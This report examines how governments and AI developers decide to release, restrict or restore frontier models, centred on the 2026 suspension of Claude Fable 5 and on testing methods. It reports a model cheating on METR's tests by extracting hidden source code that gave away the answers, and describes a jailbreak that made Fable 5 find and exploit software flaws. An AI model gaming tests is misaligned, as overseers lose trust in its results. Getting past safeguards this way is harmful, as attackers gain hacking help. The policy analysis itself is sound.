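# Transparent, technically grounded and independently reviewable processes for high-stakes AI decisions

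## What is a high-stakes AI decision, and what should a good process for it provide?

A high-stakes AI decision is a government's or AI developer's choice to release an AI model, restrict who may use it, withdraw it, restore it or keep training it, where a mistake in either direction could do serious harm. Developers make most of these decisions, but the US government made or shaped several in 2026, most visibly in June, when its order led Anthropic to switch off its model Claude Fable 5.

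In this report, a high-stakes AI decision is one that people make about what happens to an AI system, rather than a decision the system makes about a person, such as a credit score or a ruling on a welfare claim.

### Who decides what

Releasing a system is the most familiar high-stakes AI decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment as releasing an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. It lists strategies between full release and no release: gradual release, gated access, and hosted access, where customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

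Inside a company, senior management usually makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy, under which the testing team reports any result above a "Critical Capability Threshold" to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Such a threshold is a result, set in advance, that triggers a specified action. Senior leadership then approves the protective measures and makes a "go/no-go decision". Everyone in that chain works for Amazon, and the assessment gave the company 10% for having designated people who can challenge management about risk.

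It can be harder to tell who is responsible for restricting a model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). If Altman described it correctly, OpenAI released the model and the government chose who got it. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (Slaughter and May, 2026) notes that the United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI. The legal basis for restrictions therefore varies from case to case. The Fable 5 order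 rested on export controls, while OpenAI received a request.

Restoring a withdrawn model is a separate decision from withdrawing it, though it gets less attention. Someone has to judge whether the reason for the withdrawal still holds, and others can check that judgement only if the reason was written down.

A developer can also pause before it has a model to release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a large language model, when the model acquires its basic abilities from data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller internal research continued. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January"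 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That statement includes no measure of progress, so an outsider could not tell from it alone in January whether Anthropic had met the condition.

Decisions about training are also high-stakes because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. AI models had breached other companies during testing that year, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although Amodei said that no safety or security risk had prompted this delay.

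### The vocabulary of the evidence

Most of these decisions concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the state of the art across a broad set of general capability benchmarks. By that definition, an unchanged model can stop counting as a frontier model because its competitors improve.

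A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using a model for harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run automated filters over requests and answers, and monitor accounts for suspicious use. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. It is universal if it works across a wide range of harmful tasks, and narrow otherwise. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. If that is right, the existence of a jailbreak does not by itself show that a model is more dangerous than others.

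Capability gain, which many specialists call uplift, does distinguish them. It is what a model or a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what other available tools (the baseline) already allow. Suppose a tester plants ten security flaws in a piece of software, and a jailbroken model finds nine. If a model that anyone can already use also finds nine, the capability gain on this test is zero. If the best available alternative finds only two, the gain is seven.

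This gives people a reason to argue over the baseline. A developer that compares each new model with its newest rival may find a small increase in risk every time, even as models across the industry grow steadily more dangerous. A critic who compares the same model with last year's tools will find a large increase, and both will have done the arithmetic correctly.

Much of the evidence about safeguards comes from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a real adversary would, to find its weaknesses first. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government body that tests AI models), private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This is some evidence that the safeguards work, because the testers could have found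 one. The strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was, and the number of hours does not show how skilled the testers were or what they tried.

Developers report such work in a system card (sometimes called a model card), which they publish alongside a new model to describe its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added.

### Three demands on the process

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These criteria are a reasonable start, but they do not expressly require that someone be able to reverse a wrong decision. A fuller standard is that the process be transparent, technically grounded and independently reviewable. Each of these terms needs an exact definition, because a process can meet one requirement and fail the others.

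A process is transparent if the decision-maker publishes the method, the evidence and the reasons as far as safety allows. For example, publishing a working universal jailbreak as evidence would help the people whom the safeguards exist to stop. Safety can justify withholding dangerous details like this, but seldom the method or the reasons as a whole.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), which covers automated decisions on matters like credit and welfare, lists several kinds of opacity that also apply to high-stakes AI decisions. Some opacity is intentional, as when a company conceals details for commercial reasons. Some is "unwitting", because the people responsible never thought to record how they reached a decision. Some comes from publishing too much, or the wrong things, so that readers cannot find what they need.

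System cards show how publication can fall short of review. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a report can be long without being complete. Even someone who reads every page has no way to learn which tests the developer left out, or to rerun the ones it reported.

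A process is technically grounded if its conclusion follows from tests that could have come out otherwise. If every current model can help find software flaws, a test of whether one model can do so has a certain result, which cannot support treating that model differently from the rest. The same problem arises when a developer tests its safeguards only against attacks it already knows they block. Even a good test may not support the conclusion drawn from it. A narrow jailbreak that exposes minor, already known flaws is a finding, but whether it justifies withdrawing the model depends on further steps in the reasoning that somebody has to write out.

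Even when a test is sound, developers may not be required to act on its results. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Government testers could find a serious danger, and the developer could still release the model.

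The order worked less neatly in practice than its text suggested. About three weeks later, the government made its request about GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in the title of *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Such a system is arguably worse than a formal one for anyone who thinks the government got it wrong, because a court has little or nothing to set aside when the government has only made a request.

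A process is independently reviewable if a review body (a court, panel or agency outside the decision) can examine the record and has the power to confirm, change or overturn the decision. The record is the evidence and reasons the decision-maker acted on, kept so that others can examine them later. Cobbe and colleagues base their account of reviewability on English administrative law, in which judges treat a decision as a process that starts well before the decision itself and continues through to its effects. They also draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability requires an actor who gives an account, a forum that receives it, and consequences that the forum can impose.

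An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or examines its safety practices. It is not yet a review body, because it may have no power to act on its findings, even when they are right. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) favour outside testing because it reduces conflicts of interest, but warn that outsiders may lack access to critical data. They also observe that AI audits rarely hold organisations accountable, although that is their implicit goal.

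Power and access are not enough either. Suppose a closed panel of experts could inspect the model, the test logs and any secret intelligence, and make binding rulings. Its decisions could be well grounded, and developers could bring their complaints to it, but everyone else would have to take its word. Customers would not know why a product had been withdrawn, and the next developer would not know what standard to meet.

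The US testing arrangement of 2026 is an example of a closed process. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can err by leaving a dangerous model in use or by removing a safe and useful one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* addresses both mistakes when it says that government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and that regulatory power should not be overly broad or heavy-handed. The two mistakes harm different people, which partly explains why people disagree about how cautious to be.

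When a dangerous model stays in use, much of the harm falls on people and organizations that had no part in the decision and may never have used the model, such as a hospital whose records an attacker encrypts or a company whose network an AI agent enters during someone else's test. The developer may later face lawsuits or lose trust, but it earns revenue in the meantime. The harm can also be hard to trace, because victims seldom learn which tool an attacker used.

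When a government removes a safe and useful model, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a tool they had built work around. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to its withdrawn model. Removing a model may also reduce safety. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders argued that the ban disarmed defenders, who use such models to find and repair flaws, while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model, GLM-5.2. The signatories have an interest in keeping a tool they use, and their open letter doesn't measure how much defence suffered, but a review that considered only misuse would miss the harm they describe.

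The two mistakes also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A developer can switch a hosted model off and later on again, though users lose its benefits in the meantime. It cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), because anyone may have copied them, so a wrong release of this kind is permanent. This makes it attractive to restrict access first and widen it later, which limits the damage from a wrong release while still letting some users benefit. But someone has to choose those users, and everyone else has to wait.

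Developers sometimes accept expensive delays out of caution. Less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Scripps News reported that Amodei had spoken of "costly delays" to the company's models. A company that chooses its own delay knows the reasons and can end it when it likes, unlike its customers or a developer under a government order.

People also disagree about what counts as "safe", and no test will settle that. Amodei holds that developers can never bring the risks of AI to zero but can make them "very small" with the right choices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even Anthropic's standard of good practice "woefully inadequate". Someone who agrees with thezvi will count fewer withdrawals as mistakes than Amodei would, even given the same test results. Tests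 can narrow disagreement about what a model does, but how much risk to accept, for how much benefit and on whose behalf, is a value judgement, so it makes sense to require whoever makes it to publish their reasons along with the results.

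## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later, after the US government placed export controls on it. Export controls are legal limits on what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Much of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic or Amazon, whose accounts conflict on several points.

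### The release on 9 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that day. Both share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

When Fable 5 launched, the public could read how its main protection worked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for signs of danger, and when one flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

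The government knew more than the public because it had helped to test the safeguards, but it is less clear whether it agreed to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government the release date several times and met no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who made the stronger claim that the government had approved the deployment. Both statements come from Anthropic's side, and only a written record could settle which is right.

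Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the two failed to agree on limits to the military use of Anthropic's models. They also disagreed over who could use Mythos, which Anthropic had been giving to selected organisations since April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations. Citing the Washington Post, it adds that Anthropic later added about 50 more, and that officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

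The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it first threatened the controls a couple of weeks before the order. Officials therefore had a reason to restrict Mythos that was unrelated to any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

### Amazon's report reaches the government

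Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in its first days on the market. Amazon's researchers found a way to make the model identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, they also got it to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. Two sources familiar with Amazon told them that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies.

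In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, Cai and Haslett (2026) report a different account from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was answering a government request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for weaknesses in Fable 5 before the finding reached them. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

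Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. On Thursday night, then, Amazon, Anthropic and some officials knew about the jailbreak, but Fable 5's users did not.

### The order and the shutdown on 12 June

Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross discussed the model with other senior officials on Friday morning. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". That could mean anything from a full reproduction of the findings to a quick reading, and only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the order.

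The two sides describe the next few hours differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Anthropic's side also says that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic's side is the only source for that deadline. Both sides agree that Amodei told officials by phone that the bypass was narrow, but did not persuade them.

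At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying it needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

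Press reports disagreed about how much the letter explained. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy that Bloomberg saw, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn, citing a copy that Reuters saw, reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both reports can be true, since Lutnick could name a risk without giving evidence for it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

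Anthropic had to infer what had prompted the order. It wrote that evening that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports another explanation from one unnamed person, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

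None of these reasons explains the whole order. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos would explain that restriction. If the jailbreak was the danger, barring foreigners would not have stopped an American criminal from using it.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

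Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It reported on 30 June that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including older Anthropic models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. If that is right, the jailbreak added no capability on Amazon's examples.

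Anthropic reported these results itself, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison from the post, which gives no number of attempts or success rates. Also, if weak models can find every flaw in a set, that set can't show how much better a strong model would do on harder flaws. The results are therefore evidence about what Amazon demonstrated, but much weaker evidence about what the same technique might have achieved against better-defended software.

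In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and get back all its security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. This is an expert's judgement, and no published test supports it.

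The fullest outside account of Amazon's unpublished report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic privately gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report. She concluded that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that Fable 5 had done it. She thinks removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

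Moussouris's reading carries weight because she had seen the evidence and has long experience in the field, including a seat on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department itself. But Anthropic chose her and supplied the document, and she signed the security leaders' open letter against the order. Kahn (2026) also points out in *Fix this code* that a model that finds flaws to repair them could help an attacker find them. Moussouris argues that defenders gain more than attackers do, which is a judgement about harms and benefits as well as a technical finding.

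The administration was not inclined to accept her verdict. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". That objection did not address her analysis. It does illustrate a problem with letting one side pick a reviewer in the middle of a dispute, which is that the other side can dismiss her findings without reading them.

### The case for acting first

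David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" imposed controls that it wanted to lift once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand.

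Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that other officials gave Politico a similar account, saying the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

There is a good argument for the suspension. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public, and Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model with added safeguards. A trusted company then reported a way past those safeguards. On Friday afternoon officials could not know whether the gap was as narrow as Amodei said, and he had strong commercial reasons to say so. A successful attack on a bank or a power grid would be irreversible, unlike a shutdown. On that reasoning, a short pause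 was a sensible precaution even if the alarm later proved false.

Some critics of the order accept part of this. The blogger Zvi (thezvi), in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denies that there was any jailbreak and calls the affair "about as stupid as it could have been". He still thinks the White House needs the power to take such a model offline when it has a good reason, that it deserves some deference when it claims an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

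The argument supports a pause of hours or days while someone checks the finding, but it weakens with each day after that. By the second week, officials had had time to run the comparison with other models that Anthropic was describing and to say whether they disagreed with it. The 90-minute deadline is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's offer of a choice. If Anthropic really had only that long, it could have withdrawn the model but hardly fixed it, since the eventual repair came more than two weeks later.

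### The open letter and its four conditions

Stamos organised the security leaders' letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, which appeared on Sunday 14 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reported 54 signatories at publication, and Dawn reported more than 80 the same day. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

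In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, they asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific way of handling AI risk. Not all of them favoured regulating AI. If the government was going to do so, they set four conditions:

1. It should base the rules on scientific evaluations, which industry and academia help to develop.
2. It should make the rules through a democratic process.
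3. It should enforce them openly and fairly, and give companies suitable time to fix problems.
4. It should use them no more than the safety of the American public requires.

The June order failed to meet at least the second and third of these conditions. No public rule-making came before it, and Anthropic had hours at most to respond. But neither the conditions nor the statutory process that Anthropic called for on the day of the shutdown would give anyone the power to overturn a wrong decision. Anthropic repeated its call on 30 June, asking for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer.

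The letter is better evidence of what security professionals want than of what happened. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report. They wrote that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, while Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Some of them had warned about the dangers of Mythos in April, according to an Eastern Herald report cited in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. A person can fear a model and still want defenders to have it, but the signatories did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before they would support restricting it.

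### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by 14 June and met officials almost daily. The two sides were at an impasse by 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. According to press accounts at the time, the government was demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he cited "significant progress", wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He did not explain what had improved. Restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in force, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first.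 That makes sense if the main concern was who had access, since the government could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. In a post on X, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (the risk that they would reach the wrong users) and said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had led to the withdrawal.

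Anthropic pointed to a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, and Anthropic did not publish the test behind it. The company also admitted that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence, and she later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders. Whether the fix justified these drawbacks depends on how dangerous the original behaviour was, and Anthropic itself described that behaviour as routine defensive work.

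Anthropic adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the government acted against the model. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public was unlikely to see the tests.

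In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A White House official had earlier pointed to the NSA. Both agencies may have contributed, but their conclusions are not public, and neither statement establishes what officials knew at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

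### Was the process transparent?

The process was not transparent. The public learned the government's reasons from leaked letters, social media posts and unnamed officials. The danger of helping attackers can't fully explain the government's silence, because Moussouris described the technique in public within days of the order, and a comparison of Fable 5 with other models would have given attackers no instructions. Anthropic published far more than the government did, but it chose what to publish and had a commercial interest in ending the suspension. Amazon, whose researchers produced the original evidence, published nothing about it.

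### Was it technically grounded?

The order had some technical basis, since Amazon's finding was real and Anthropic confirmed it. But to justify a worldwide shutdown on technical grounds, officials needed to show that the jailbreak gave attackers a real capability gain. The closest any official came to claiming this was telling Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That statement concerned the underlying model's full capabilities, while the dispute was about how much of those capabilities the jailbreak made available.

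A secret assessment may have filled the gap, so the evidence does not prove that the government was wrong. The decision to restore Fable 5 has the same weakness. An outsider who believes the model was dangerous in June has only Anthropic's 99% figure and its account of CAISI's view as evidence that the model was safe in July.

### Was it independently reviewable?

The Commerce Department imposed, loosened and withdrew the controls without needing agreement from anyone outside the administration. Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Members of both parties questioned his bureau's approach at the hearing, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. But the committee could only ask questions, and the department had already withdrawn the controls.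 A company that was not part of the negotiations filed a lawsuit on 23 June, a week before the government made the order moot. The suspension ended through a negotiation between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, so no neutral body ruled on whether the order had been right.

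## What must be settled and published before a model is tested?

In the Fable 5 dispute, the government and Anthropic began arguing over what counts as a serious jailbreak only after Amazon had found a jailbreak. By then each side had a position to defend. If they had agreed on the test beforehand, neither could have chosen the rules to suit the result, though they could still have disagreed about it.

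A methodology is the full account of how testers run a test, score it and turn the score into a conclusion. Kim and colleagues argue that an AI audit should compare a system's behaviour with standards set in advance. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no shared rules for what their reports must include, and that system cards can give little detail about how developers reached their results. Several evaluation groups have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which includes questions about the conditions of a test and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

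### What a methodology should contain

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help criminals break into hospital networks. Before anyone runs a test, it should publish nine things:

1. The harm it fears, including who would cause it. Helping a beginner attack a badly defended clinic and helping a skilled gang shut down a national health service are different dangers, and a model could pose one without the other.
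2. The kinds of task that stand in for that harm, with their number and difficulty. They must include some that ordinary models fail.
3. The exact version of the model, and which safeguards are on. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could do, while a test with them off shows what someone could do after a jailbreak.
4. The effort testers will spend drawing out the model's abilities, such as the number of attempts, the time and the tools. A low score may only mean that they gave up early.
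5. The scoring rule, including what counts as partial success and what counts as cheating.
6. The baseline. Testers should give the other models or tools the same tasks and the same effort, or the comparison will not measure capability gain.
7. The uncertainty, meaning how testers will calculate the range of values that fit the data, and what happens if the threshold falls inside that range.
8. The threshold.
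9. The action that crossing it triggers, who takes it and how soon. Without this, two officials could accept the same result, and one would withdraw the model while the other asked for a repair.

Two tests from 2026 show how much can depend on some of these choices, even though they look like details a competent tester could settle during testing.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that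 detailed the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The longest estimate is more than twenty times the shortest, although the model and its answers were the same. Leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which helps to explain why the middle estimate's upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. The test had few long tasks to begin with; only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

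The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the harm the test is meant to detect. If officials fear that a model could do weeks of research unaided, they learn little from a task on which it cheated, because it neither did the work nor showed that it couldn't. The cheating is the most important finding if they fear that a model will break the limits its operators set, and recording it as an ordinary failure would hide it.

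METR had a standard rule, so readers can see that it did not pick the 11.3-hour figure afterwards. But METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be right, but readers cannot retrace it because METR's post does not include those scores.

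### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and tests models through a harness. This software shows the model each stage of a game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

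The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed for it. OpenAI's features carry Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI had argued for those features five weeks before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

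OpenAI wants testers to use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize wants a common, minimal setup to compare companies fairly, and it believes a truly general intelligence should manage with that. Both reasons are good, but they suit different decisions. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release should usually care more about the higher score, because a serious attacker would use the best software available. Someone comparing two companies' models needs to use the same harness for both.

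Comparing one model's score with OpenAI's features to another's score without them is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated example, which compared Astra's 99.9% with the features to Sol's 7.8% without them. TNW had published the comparison itself.

Reasoning effort also changed the result. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with OpenAI's reasoning setting on low and 62.7% with it on maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. A rule restricting any model that scored above 80% would have restricted Astra if it was tested with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness, whatever the level of effort.

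ARC Prize handled the disagreement well by labelling both scores and documenting both approaches in its published code and testing policy. But it published Astra's results in the same post that announced it would report both scores. That does little harm on a public leaderboard. If a test decided whether a company could sell its product, whoever chose the harness after seeing both scores would also be choosing the outcome.

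### Developers' frameworks as decision rules

The largest developers publish their own thresholds and the actions that should follow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework each tie levels of dangerous capability to protections that the company commits to having in place. A good framework would let an outsider with the test results work out what the company will do next.

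Anthropic's policy became harder to use in this way in February 2026, when the company replaced it with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The change has some justification, since a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on. But an outsider who wants to predict a pause must now judge how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends partly on models its rivals have not released. The regular risk reports introduced in the new version do not make that lead easier to check.

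OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity under its framework, and on 1 September it gave the model that rating. Under version 2 of the framework, which METR used in June, a model is Critical, roughly, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't give a number for "many" or name a test that a model must pass.

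An outsider could have guessed that Astra would come close to the line, but could not have derived the rating from its scores. Willison lists some of the results OpenAI published. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Sol had scored 78.5%, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, where Sol had scored 30.3%. The perfect score might suggest that Astra had crossed the line, but the ExploitGym score suggests that it still failed more often than it succeeded.

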